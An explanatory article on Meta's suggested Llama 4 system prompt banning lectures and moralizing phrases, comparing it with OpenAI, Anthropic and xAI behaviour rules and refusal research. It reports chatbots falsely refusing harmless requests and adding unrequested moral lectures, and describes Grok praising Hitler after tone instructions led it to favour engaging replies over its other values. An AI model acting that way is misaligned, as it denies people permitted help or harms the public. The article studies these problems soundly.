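# Meta's Suggested System Prompt for Llama 4 and Its Instructions Against Lecturing and Moralizing

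## The suggested system prompt and Meta's reasons for it

Meta released Llama 4, a family of large language models, on April 5, 2025, along with a suggested system prompt. The prompt is about 240 words of instructions that developers can place before every conversation to set the model's manner. Most of the instructions are ordinary for a chatbot, but in three short paragraphs Meta tells the model never to lecture people to be nicer or more inclusive, never to use phrases that imply moral superiority, and not to refuse political prompts. Some readers saw those lines as respect for users, and others saw them as a political gesture. Much of that disagreement depends on what kind of text the prompt is, who has to use it, and what reasons Meta gave for it.

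### The models, and where a system prompt fits

The release consisted of two models, Scout and Maverick, which accept text and images and produce text. *Llama 4*, Meta's documentation page for developers, lists Scout at 109 billion parameters (the numerical values that training sets) and Maverick at 400 billion. Each model uses only 17 billion parameters to process a given piece of text, because it divides part of its network into "experts" and uses a small share of them at a time.

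Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, requires users to accept Meta's license first. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* notes that the license grants no rights in these models to people domiciled in the European Union or companies based there, though they may use products that other firms build on them. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) collected early figures showing that even a heavily compressed Scout needs a Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory, so renting access from a hosting company is often easier. Meta has since moved on to newer models under the name Muse, but its product page, *Llama 4*, still offered Scout and Maverick for download in August 2026. Whoever runs a downloaded copy, not Meta, decides what prompt goes with it.

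A system prompt is text that comes before a conversation and tells the model how to behave in it. Meta distinguishes four roles in an exchange with Llama 4: the system, which sets the context and rules; the user; the assistant, which is the model; and the tool, which is used for results from other software. The developer's program joins these messages, marking where each begins, and the model generates the text that follows. The system prompt is part of the model's input and doesn't change its parameters, so it has no effect on later conversations that leave it out.

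Post-training changes a model's parameters. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Scout's contained about 40 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), including public Facebook and Instagram posts, according to its model card (Meta, 2025), the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, tests, limits and intended use. At this stage the model only continues the text it is given. In one example on the documentation page, it receives a short list of fruits with their French names, the last one missing. It supplies "cerise" for cherry and then adds dates, elderberries and figs, because a list item is usually followed by another. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of the answers it wants, until the model responds as an assistant would. The resulting habits are stored in the parameters that other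 developers download. They can use a system prompt to counteract these habits, but removing them takes more training.

### What the prompt contains

The template opens by describing the model as an "expert conversationalist" who is "companionable and confident" and at ease in several registers, from humor to problem-solving. It then tells the model to work out what the user wants, and not to be so eager to help that it overlooks someone who wanted small talk, comfort or a chance to vent. It adds that people sometimes just want a listener. For all other requests, it asks for in-depth answers that are organized to help people make decisions and free of "templated language", or stock formulas.

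The third paragraph bans lecturing. The model may also write in any voice or perspective a user asks for, such as in an essay or a tweet, and need not be respectful when a user prompts it to say something rude. Meta then rules out phrases that imply "moral superiority or a sense of authority". Its examples include "it's unethical to" and milder phrases such as "it's worth noting" and "Remember". The fifth paragraph covers politics in two sentences. The last gives the model's name, its August 2024 knowledge cutoff and a list of twelve languages, with an instruction to answer in the user's own language unless asked otherwise.

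The template contains nothing about weapons, self-harm, crime or any other dangerous subject. In the model card, Meta says it trains the model against a standard set of risks and developers are then "in the driver seat" for the rest, adding their own policies and safeguards. Meta offers them several safeguards, including Llama Guard, a separate model that screens users' inputs and the model's outputs. The suggested prompt deals with manner and with refusals of harmless or political requests, so it is a poor guide to what Llama 4 will decline on safety grounds.

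### A template in two versions

Meta put the prompt on the documentation page and in the model card. In both, Meta introduces it as a "basic template" that developers should adapt to their needs.

Meta did not use the template in its own worked examples. On the same documentation page, the system prompt in a sample conversation is just "You are a helpful assistant". The examples in which the model calls outside functions, such as a weather service, have a long and fairly strict list of rules about function calls. The examples with images have no system prompt at all. Hosting companies have also used other prompts. The sample code in Cloudflare's *llama 4 scout 17b 16e instruct* uses "You are a friendly assistant" instead of Meta's 240-word template.

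The *Meta Transparency Report*, a December 2025 assessment by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), describes the text as a potential system prompt that Meta suggests. It says there appears to be no built-in prompt that applies when a developer supplies none, though the assessors wanted confirmation. The examples without any system message are consistent with this. A person chatting with Llama 4 through a company's app usually can't tell whether the answers were written under these instructions. Meta also did not present the template as the prompt behind its own assistant, Meta AI, so evidence about how that assistant behaves is not, by itself, evidence about what the template does.

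Apart from spacing, the two published versions differ only in the line on politics. On the documentation page, Meta tells the model not to refuse "political prompts" and says it can help users express their opinion. In the card, Meta tells the model not to refuse "prompts about political and social issues" and says it can help users express their opinion "and access information". Microsoft and NVIDIA, which host the model, reproduce the card with this longer wording, Microsoft on its model page and NVIDIA in *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*.

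The small difference in wording somewhat changes how the line reads. The documentation page's "political prompts" could mean little more than requests for campaign slogans and partisan essays. The card's phrase plainly includes social questions that a user may not think of as politics, and its mention of information extends it to factual answers as well as opinions written on the user's behalf.

It is unclear which wording Meta wrote first. On release day Willison quoted the shorter one and gave the model card as his source, but a copy of the card saved four days later, on April 9, has the longer one. Meta may have revised the card in between, or Willison may have been reading the documentation page, which sits under the heading "Model Cards & Prompt formats", and called it the card. If Meta did revise the card, it did so within days and never made the same change to the documentation page,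 so the revision would be weak evidence that Meta had changed its mind.

### Meta's stated reasons

Meta justifies the prompt in one sentence on the documentation page, saying that a good system prompt can reduce false refusals and the "preachy" language common in language models' answers. In the model card, Meta repeats this, also calls the unwanted language "templated", and adds that system prompts can make a model more conversational and better at choosing a suitable format.

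A false refusal is a refusal to answer a harmless request. A standard example is a user who asks for help killing time at the airport and is refused because a badly tuned model reacts to the word "killing." Ollama's *Llama 3 is not very censored* (2024), a blog post from a company that makes software for running models on one's own computer, used this request to demonstrate Llama 3, the predecessor of Llama 4, and put Llama 3's false refusals at less than a third of Llama 2's. "Preachy" is Meta's word for moralizing that the user did not ask for. Leqi Zhong's *‘Llama 2 went on a rampage about political correctness’*, in the Daily Dot, reported that Reddit users were complaining of lectures about values and ethics from Llama 2, along with safety warnings and refusals. Not all of the complaints were about harmless requests (one concerned the ingredients of methamphetamine), but they showed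 real irritation with the lecturing.

So the problem existed before the prompt did. It is harder to say whether the prompt helps, because Meta published no figures. Meta introduces the claim in the card with "We've seen" and gives no other support for it. The card's benchmark tables cover reasoning, coding, images, languages and long documents, but none of them measures refusals or moralizing, with or without the template.

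In the passages that introduce the template, Meta presents preachiness as poor style and false refusals as poor service, and it gives no political reasons for the template. Meta did say in a note accompanying the Llama 4 release that leading language models have historically leaned left, a remark that Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) quoted and questioned, but that was a claim about models rather than a reason for the template.

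### The same aims in post-training

The system prompt was the lighter of two methods Meta used to address these faults. In the model card, just before the passage on system prompts, Meta describes targeting the same faults in training.

Meta wrote that it put "great emphasis" on getting the model to stop refusing benign requests. It did this through its safety data, the example requests and responses from which a model learns what to decline. Meta included adversarial requests, which try to trick a model into doing harm, and borderline ones, which are close to what it should decline. Training on both should teach a model to tell a request that sounds bad from one that is bad. Training only on plainly harmful requests might teach it to refuse requests because of their wording. Meta also rewrote the responses in this data to follow tone guidelines, so that even justified refusals would not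 moralize. The card does not include the guidelines.

According to the model card, Meta "targeted removing preachy and overly moralizing language" and improved the model's use of headers, lists and tables as part of the same work. To get the tone it wanted, Meta also worked on steerability, meaning how readily a model takes on the tone or rules that a system prompt sets. A more steerable model should follow Meta's template more closely, but it should also follow a developer who deletes the template and asks for a stern moral tutor.

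On release day, Willison suggested that system prompts like this one sometimes reveal behavioral problems that a model still had after training. If so, the banned phrases are habits that Llama 4 retained. This is a reasonable guess, and Meta's wording is consistent with it, since targeting a behavior doesn't necessarily remove it. But Meta describes preachy patterns as common to language models in general, so the list could just as easily be a precaution based on older models. Meta has not published a count of how often Llama 4 uses these phrases without a system prompt, which would be needed to settle the question.

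The card ends with a section on considerations and limitations, where Meta wrote that its AI is "anchored on the values of freedom of expression" and that it respects people's autonomy in how they use the technology. Meta added that Llama 4 takes users and their needs as they are, "without inserting unnecessary judgment", since content that looks problematic in one setting can be valuable in another. It then gave the standard caution that nobody can predict all of the model's outputs, that some may be objectionable, and that developers should do their own safety testing before they deploy it.

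In the technical passages, Meta treats an unrequested lecture as a defect, much like a misplaced header. In the closing statement, Meta gives a different kind of reason, that leaving the lecture out respects the user, and names free expression as the value behind it. A reader can accept the first reason and doubt the second, or suspect that Meta wrote the second for an audience beyond developers. However, the closing statement covers the model as a whole and does not mention the template.

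Meta also changed some of the card's standard wording between generations. In the Llama 3 card of April 2024, Meta (2024) promised future versions "as we improve model safety with community feedback". The Llama 4 card changes "model safety" to "model behavior" and "will be released" to "may be released". These edits are weak evidence of a change in priorities, since the newer card still covers safety testing at length. The passages on refusals and tone suggest continuity, because Meta presents both as extensions of work it began with Llama 3. By Meta's account, the effort against moralizing is therefore at least a year older than the template.

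## What each instruction asks for and what it can change

Meta's template targets several chatbot habits, from giving unwanted advice to refusing political requests. Some of the instructions are flat bans and others are permissions, so they differ in force. No published test appears to compare Llama 4's answers with and without this prompt, so any estimate of its effect has to rely on its wording and on experiments with other models and prompts.

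### Listening and lecturing

The instruction about listening is for people who want company more than answers. Meta tells the model not to be so helpful that it misses what such a person wants. For example, if someone writes that they are fed up because their manager has moved a deadline again, eight bullet points on workplace communication would not follow the instruction. A compliant reply would be short, acknowledge the annoyance, perhaps ask what happened, and leave advice until the person asks for it.

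People often vent and ask for help in the same message, and Meta doesn't tell the model how to judge which matters more or when to stop listening. If someone complains about work and then mentions not wanting to live, sympathy alone isn't enough, so a developer has to rely on the model's safety training or add a rule. A less judgmental manner might still help in such cases. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and had another model classify the replies. About 40% of the refusals to requests about suicide and self-harm described the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude.

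The ban on lecturing people "to be nicer or more inclusive" targets answers that do what the user asked but also correct the user's attitude. For example, if a user asks for a joke about a brother-in-law's cooking, a model following the instruction would tell the joke without adding a reminder that humor should bring people together.

This line covers only lectures about niceness and inclusion, not those about drinking, money or the climate, though the later ban on moral superiority probably covers most of those. It is also unclear what counts as a lecture. Suppose an employer asks why so few women apply for a job, and the wording of the advertisement is part of the reason. The useful answer is about inclusion, and the employer asked for it. Meta's wording allows that answer, but a model that avoided the whole subject would withhold it.

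### Requested voices and rudeness

The next two lines are permissions. The model "can" write in a requested voice, and it does not have to be respectful when a user "prompts you to say something rude". These lines address the habits of declining one-sided writing, softening it, or adding a disclaimer. Because Meta wrote "can" and not "must", a model that declines a particular voice has not broken the rule.

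"Prompts" is ambiguous as well. It most naturally means that the user asks for rude text, but it could also mean that the user provokes the model, which would let the model answer an insult with an insult. A company with a customer-service chatbot would want to rule out the second reading.

Suppose a user asks for a rude tweet about the town council's plan to charge for parking on Sundays. A preachy model might offer a "firm but respectful" version and add that councillors work hard and deserve constructive feedback. With these lines in its prompt, the model could just write the tweet: "Our council can't fix a pothole six days a week, so on the seventh it'll charge you to park in one." Both this example and the later one about medicine are invented, not real output from Llama 4.

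That answer takes the user's side, skips the lecture and doesn't treat local politics as a reason to refuse. The template gives much less guidance if the user then asks for a tweet mocking a named councillor's looks or religion, because Meta's line on respect makes no exception based on the target. The result then depends on the model's post-training and any separate filter the developer runs. Meta also gives no instruction about accuracy in these lines, so a model writing in the user's voice isn't told to check whether the council has fixed plenty of potholes.

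### The banned phrases

The ban on phrases is the easiest instruction about manner to check, because a developer can search the model's answers for "it's crucial to" and the other banned phrases. It targets stock openings that introduce a caveat or a moral. Li and colleagues use a similar category, the "statement of principle", for broad moral platitudes not adapted to the request. One of their examples is "It is important to respect every individual."

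Several phrases on Meta's list have no moral content. In a recipe, "it's important to" can introduce advice about letting the dough rest, and "Remember" can introduce a reminder to preheat the oven. A model could also avoid every phrase on the list and still write that decent people don't behave this way. Meta covers this with "including but not limited to", but the rule then depends on the model's judgment of what implies "moral superiority or a sense of authority". Banning a sense of authority is strange, since a correct answer about tax deadlines ought to sound authoritative. And if a user asks whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages, an honest answer may start with "it's unethical to". Meta says the model "never" uses such phrases, but ends the paragraph with the milder "Avoid using these."

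In the second constructed example, a user who has started a new medicine asks about drinking at a wedding on Saturday. A stock answer would say that "it's important to" remember that alcohol can interact with medication and that "it's crucial to" consult a doctor, and both phrases break the ban. The model can still give the warning without them: "Some medicines are dangerous with alcohol, so don't drink until a pharmacist has checked yours. Which one is it?" This version is shorter and more useful, which is a good argument for Meta's rule.

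The model may still drop the warning along with the phrase. It might describe how people usually take the medicine and wish the user a good time at the wedding. A language model generates each piece of text based on what came before, and phrases like "it's important to" often lead into warnings, so making the phrase less likely can also make the warning less likely. The ban on "a sense of authority" adds to the risk, because "don't drink" is more commanding than the phrase it replaces. How often Llama 4 would make this mistake is unknown. A health app's developer could reduce the risk by adding an instruction to state dangers plainly, then testing the app on a few hundred medical questions.

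### Refusals, political and otherwise

Meta forbids refusals only for political prompts, which is narrower than its stated aim of reducing false refusals in general. A model that refuses to answer a question about killing time at the airport breaks no rule in the template, and Meta left that problem to post-training. The model can also still refuse a request for help with a weapon, although the ban on phrases limits how it can word the refusal.

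The way a chatbot refuses a request affects how users see the reply. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,840 ratings of chatbot replies from 480 people in the United States. Participants read requests, imagined having a harmless or malicious motive for each, and rated replies that GPT-4o had written in advance. They preferred full answers whatever the motive. The best alternative was partial compliance, in which the reply gives general information without usable details and never openly refuses. It reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, which did worst. Refusals with an explanation did somewhat better than flat ones, particularly on transparency.

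These results support Meta's aim of refusing less but suggest a risk in its method. "It's unethical to" often introduces the reason for a refusal. If the model removes the reason along with the phrase, an explained refusal becomes a flat one, the kind participants liked least. Zheng and colleagues did not compare preachy replies with plain ones, so we can't tell from their figures how much people dislike being lectured. A preference for full answers is also not a good reason to help someone with a malicious request.

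Li and colleagues measured moralizing in refusals but did not ask users to rate it. Across their 16 models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. The two Llama 3.1 models were unusual in that most of their refusals gave no reason (77% for the smaller model and 68% for the larger). Only about one in ten of their refusals described the request as wrong, compared with 55% to 91% for most of the other models. Llama 4 was not in the main comparison, but if its refusals resemble those of Llama 3.1, the phrase list would remove little from them and would mainly affect ordinary answers.

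The political line also leaves open what counts as a refusal. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the expert body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers, satirical limericks and yes-or-no opinions about governments. It counted both-sides answers without a yes or no as refusals, along with limericks that contained no criticism. Meta's line is less demanding, since Meta says the model can help users express "their opinion" but doesn't say whether it should offer its own. The difference matters for Llama 4 Maverick, which, according to *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), refused in 29.8% of conversations that asked for its view directly but in 1% or fewer when the user argued a position instead.

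The scope of "political" is just as open. The Board also asked for limericks endorsing violence against leaders and for arguments justifying such violence, and the models refused more than 90% of these requests. The requests are political, so Meta's line, read literally, would forbid refusing them. Meta probably didn't intend that, but the template has no exception for violence.

### How the prompt competes with training

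The template should make Llama 4 less likely to start a sentence with "it's worth noting," but it doesn't remove the trained habit, which returns if a developer deletes the template.

Nothing in the software forces the model to obey, either. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain that developers train models to give system prompts priority over other messages, but that this learned behavior can fail. They tested this by adding between 1 and 20 rules, each requiring a particular output under a particular condition, to the system prompt of a text adventure game. The models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew. Meta's template contains few rules this exact, so it should be manageable on its own, but it becomes harder to follow if a developer adds a page of product rules. Models have improved since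 early 2025, but Llama 4 dates from the same period as the models in this test.

Bans on particular words have a further problem, which Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Rana wrote 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told the model not to use that word. For each prompt, Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give the word if nothing forbade it. Over 40,000 answers, the chance of a violation was roughly

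σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model broke the ban in 5% of answers when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher. So a ban works worst on the words a model is most inclined to use, which are the ones a developer would most want to ban. Naming the word can even backfire. In 27% of the failures, the instruction made the forbidden word more likely, and Rana suggests phrasing such instructions without it. Meta names six phrases.

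Rana's figures probably overstate the problem for Meta's list, because a model can drop "it's important to" and still make its point, but has no good one-word answer left if it can't say "Paris". *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It tested two open-weight models on Taboo in Italian, where they had to describe a word in up to 30 words without using five forbidden words or their relatives. Google's small Gemma 3 model complied in 91.2% of its descriptions, up from 34.0% when it wasn't told which words to avoid. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied in 97.4% when it reasoned in writing first, but in only 72.2% with reasoning switched off. Meta released Scout and Maverick without a reasoning version, so the figures without reasoning are the better guide, although both Llama models are much larger than the two tested and may do better.

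Candussio and colleagues also tried blocking the forbidden words in software during text generation. Gemma's compliance rose to between 96% and 99%, depending on the method, and its descriptions were usually easier for another model to guess. They suggest that a model told to avoid certain words probably becomes overly cautious and gives less information, while blocking the words pushes it toward a precise paraphrase. In the medicine example, an overly cautious model might leave out the warning. Developers who run Llama 4 themselves could block Meta's six phrases in the same way, but they would also lose the harmless uses, including the reminder about the oven.

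Willison's release-day remark about habits left over from training concerned the competition between prompt and training, but it was an inference from the prompt's wording, not a finding about Llama 4. A year later, Willison (2026) quoted the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which forbid talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and other creatures unless clearly relevant. OpenAI very likely wrote this because the model had been bringing up goblins. Meta's list of phrases is weaker evidence that Llama 4 had been using them, because they are common in the output of many models.

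### Prompt changes in other models

Testing the template directly would be fairly simple. A researcher would give Llama 4 the same requests with the full template, with no system prompt, and with one instruction removed at a time, then count refusals, banned phrases and missing warnings. Until someone does this, the nearest evidence comes from changes to other models' prompts.

SpeechMap, an open research project that tracks whether models help with controversial speech or refuse, first gave Grok 4 Fast an unusually low score for an xAI model. xAI then changed the system prompt it adds to the model and asked for a retest. The score rose from 77.5% to 94.1% for the version with reasoning, and from 77.9% to 97.9% for the version without it.

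So a prompt can change refusals a great deal, but Meta's line may not do the same for Llama 4. SpeechMap doesn't give xAI's wording, and xAI may have removed a restrictive instruction from the old prompt, which would be easier than overriding behavior learned in training. The Oversight Board warns that restrictions built into a model may be much harder for other companies to override.

The main experiment on political lean is a 2025 study by Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had Americans compare the answers for slant. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. When the researchers added a short instruction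 to be neutral, participants saw less of a lean, and the effect was strongest among Republicans.

Harrison (2025) reported in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that participants also rated the neutral answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the models that produced them. Those answers more often contained terms such as "balance", "complex" and "careful consideration".

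This is good evidence that a sentence or two in a prompt can change how people perceive a model's politics. But Meta's template has no instruction to be neutral. A model could follow every line of it, write any partisan essay a user requests, and still lean left or right when answering a plain question. An instruction to be neutral may even conflict with the template, because "careful consideration" is close to the stock language that Meta wants to remove. Hall also told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea", since some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant.

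Charged prompts are a harder case than the plain questions in that study. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 participants gave 208,152 evaluations of 1,600 answers from leading models to 200 prompts by Reddit users. They approved of the answers significantly less often when the prompt was charged than when it raised the same issue neutrally. Meta wrote much of the template with people who want to vent, be rude or argue about politics in mind, and these users often write charged prompts. An instruction not to refuse gets them an answer, but it gives the model little guidance on writing one that people on both sides would accept.

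## How it compares with other written rules for model behavior

Other developers have also told their models not to moralize, usually in a behavioral specification, a written statement of how their models should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published one, and both documents include rules on when to warn or refuse. xAI has published the system prompts for its chatbot Grok, which are closer in form to Meta's template.

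### What each document governs

OpenAI often revises its specification, the Model Spec. The version closest in date to Llama 4 is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of April 11, published six days after Meta released its models. That is probably too soon to be a response to Meta. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier rewrite, had already described models that explore any topic and don't steer users with an agenda.

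In 2023, Anthropic published a short list of principles called a constitution for its model Claude, and in January 2026 it replaced the list with a much longer document. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorized change to one of them made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

| Document | Which models it covers | Used in training? | Reasons given to the model | How it settles conflicts |
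|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's template | Copies of Llama 4 whose developers adopt it | Not as far as Meta has disclosed | None | No ranking |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's models, including in other companies' products | Yes | Yes, with worked examples | Ranked levels of authority |
| Anthropic's 2026 constitution | Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models | Yes | Yes, at length | An order of priorities and a few absolute limits |
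| xAI's Grok prompts | Grok in xAI's own products | Written for use at the time of a conversation | Few | Later versions put a short safety policy first |

The last column matters most when instructions conflict. In the April version, OpenAI assigned every instruction to one of four levels, which were platform, developer, user and guideline. Developers and users can't override platform rules, which mostly prohibit serious harm. Context alone can override a guideline, so if someone asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, it will swear without being told to. OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at this lowest level, including most of its rules on tone, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

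Under this scheme, Meta's template would count as a developer's message. If a developer used it with an OpenAI model, its instructions on manner would replace OpenAI's defaults, but its line on political refusals would not override OpenAI's platform rule against targeted political manipulation. Llama 4 has no published ranking like this, so a developer can't look up whether the template or the model's safety training should take precedence when they conflict.

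A specification describes intended behavior, which a model may not always match. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, although it was training them to follow it.

### Moralizing, warnings and refusals

OpenAI's April version makes Meta's complaint in almost the same words: "Refusals should never be preachy." In one example, a user asks for racist jokes. The approved answer is "Sorry, I can't help with that." The rejected answer also refuses, but adds that "It's important to treat everyone with kindness." Both companies would cut that sentence, since it contains one of Meta's banned phrases and lectures the user about being nicer. Unlike Meta's template, OpenAI's version also settles whether the model should write the jokes.

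OpenAI applies the same rule to requests that the model should fulfill. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without first raising ethical questions, and mention regulation because it affects the business. If a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, OpenAI says an answer that pushes adoption is too moralistic. The model should not even point out that Massachusetts is technically a commonwealth when a user calls it their favorite state.

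OpenAI differs most from Meta on warnings. For medical, legal and financial questions, it asks for a concise disclaimer or a suggestion to see a professional. In one example, a user who takes fentanyl twice a week asks if that is bad. The approved answer describes the risk of overdose and addiction and suggests talking to a healthcare provider. The rejected one covers much of the same danger but opens with an apology that the model "cannot in good conscience" endorse the drug. A model trained on such pairs can learn to drop the moral judgment and keep the warning, which it can't learn from a list of banned phrases.

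One of OpenAI's approved answers uses "Remember", a phrase that Meta bans. In the reply to a user in the United States who is thinking about suicide, the model acknowledges the person's pain, gives two crisis contacts and ends with "Remember, it's okay to ask for help". A developer using Meta's template for a support service would have reason to remove "Remember" from the list of banned phrases.

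OpenAI's guidance on listening was similar to Meta's at first. OpenAI also tells its models that a user may just want a conversation partner, and that when the subject is mental health they should help the person feel heard instead of trying to fix the problem. OpenAI has since added limits. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 revision extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania, and added a top-level section discouraging language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. A December revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Meta's template is meant to make the model companionable but has no such limits.

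In April 2025, OpenAI wanted most refusals to be one sentence, with a brief apology and no explanation beyond being unable to help. That avoids preaching, but it is close to the flat refusal that participants liked least in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. In September 2025, OpenAI replaced this style with "safe completion", which it expected to make answers near safety limits more helpful and transparent. The new approach resembles the partial compliance that those participants preferred to any refusal. Meta never updated its template in this way, and the template doesn't describe what a good refusal should contain.

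Anthropic objected to moralizing even earlier, in its 2023 constitution for Claude. One principle favored the less harmful of two answers but warned against choosing ones that were "too preachy, obnoxious or overly-reactive". During training, Anthropic had a model compare pairs of answers using one principle at a time, then trained Claude to give the kind of answer the model chose. Because each principle came up many times, Anthropic could include some that favored caution and others that discouraged condescension, without ranking them.

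In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic treats needless caveats, unrequested moralizing and refusals based on unlikely harms as failures of over-caution, and explains that unhelpful answers have downsides too. It also keeps exceptions that businesses building on Claude cannot remove. For example, Claude should always point people to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, and it should not deceive users in ways that damage their interests. Meta's aim for tone is compatible with these rules, but Anthropic treats it as one consideration among several.

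### Political topics

OpenAI's April rules on politics are at least as permissive as Meta's in most cases. Under these rules, the model should not avoid a subject just because it is controversial, and OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "is itself a form of agenda". The model should write a persuasive speech for a candidate, argue for a three-story limit on city buildings, or criticize OpenAI for keeping its models closed.

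When a user asks for the model's own view, OpenAI prefers neutrality. If asked whether it believes in affirmative action, the model may say it has no opinion and offer to set out both sides. The Oversight Board counted some such answers as refusals in its tests, but they are the default under OpenAI's rules. A developer can change that default to have the model argue against affirmative action. Meta's template does not settle whether the model should give its own view.

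OpenAI then makes exceptions that Meta does not:

- The model should not help manipulate the views of a particular person or group. It should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use young Britons' economic anxieties to stir up anti-government feeling.
- It should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong, instead of presenting perspectives on them.
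- It should not change its factual claims to match a user's politics.

Meta's line on political refusals has no exception for the letter about the mayor or for violence, and the ban on moral superiority could make Llama 4 hesitate over the question about slavery. Safety training may well prevent both mistakes. OpenAI also gives the example of a request to argue that Stalin was a good leader. The approved answer notes that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths, then makes the case, citing industrialization. A user could see the note about the deaths as accurate context or as the sort of caveat Meta wants to remove.

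Anthropic's 2026 position is similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic says Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not share its opinions on divisive issues. It adds that this does not justify false balance, so Claude should speak plainly where the evidence is clear, even if one side dislikes the answer.

xAI's prompts show what can go wrong with short instructions about tone. In July 2025 xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims "as long as they are well substantiated". That condition about accuracy is missing from Meta's template. Days later, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI removed the line. xAI blamed other instructions that had been active for about 16 hours, including one telling Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct and another telling it to reflect the tone of the post it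 was answering. By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its other values.

This is not evidence that Meta's template would have the same result, because the template is milder, Llama 4 is a different model, and Grok was replying in public threads that sometimes contained extremist posts. But the episode is a good reason for developers to test instructions about tone together with their safety rules, especially when no rule sets which takes priority.

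### What Meta discloses about its own rules

Stanford CRFM's December 2025 transparency assessment scored Meta on three questions relevant to the template. Meta received one point for disclosing the response characteristics it wants, because its model card describes reducing preachy language and refusals, and another for disclosing a system prompt. It received no point for disclosing which behaviors are permitted, restricted and prohibited.

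Giving Meta the point for the system prompt was somewhat generous, because the point is for disclosing the default prompt in at least one distribution channel, and the assessors themselves thought Llama 4 had no built-in default. Meta had answered the question about permitted and prohibited behavior by citing the hazard categories of Llama Guard, its separate screening model, which range from violent crime to elections. The assessors objected that Meta doesn't disclose how Llama Guard is applied to Llama 4's outputs. An outsider can therefore find out what tone Meta wanted, but not the full set of rules for what the model should and shouldn't do.

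Meta had detailed rules for its own chatbots. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It defined which outputs staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta AI and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

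The standards barred Meta AI from giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice using words such as "I recommend", but they allowed chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children and to write statements demeaning people on the basis of race. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

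These standards described the limits of acceptable output, not what Meta considered ideal, and Reuters did not report that they governed the Llama 4 template. They still help in judging how much readers can learn from the template. Meta published only a few short paragraphs on manner, while its private rules on content ran to hundreds of pages and covered far more serious decisions. Publishing a specification doesn't guarantee good rules, but outsiders could have challenged the passage about children much sooner if they had been able to read it.

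### Testing models against the specifications

Publishing rules also lets researchers check whether models follow them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) audited 16 models from six developers, including Llama 4 Maverick and the older Llama 3.1 405B. The audit used OpenAI's April Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and the rules for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot from Google's DeepMind.

The researchers split the three documents into 118 statements and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write scenarios to test each one. For a rule about realistic optimism, it might write a message from a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, and checked a small sample by hand. Each audited model answered the prompts, and three of them (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) also judged whether each answer complied.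 The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a model would comply with its developer's rules when a model from the same developer was the judge.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's principles 84% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with the Sparrow rules 64% of the time. For GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's rules, the paper reports 74% in its results and 79% in its introduction. These figures depend on the judges, and Gemini was a more lenient judge than GPT-4.1. The researchers found that judges could mark a sensible answer as a failure when a rule was badly worded.

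Meta has no equivalent score because none of the three documents the researchers accepted as behavioral specifications came from Meta. They tested the Llama models on the other companies' rules, but those results measure how closely Llama's behavior matches what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google wanted, so a low score wouldn't mean that Llama 4 had failed to behave as Meta had said it would.

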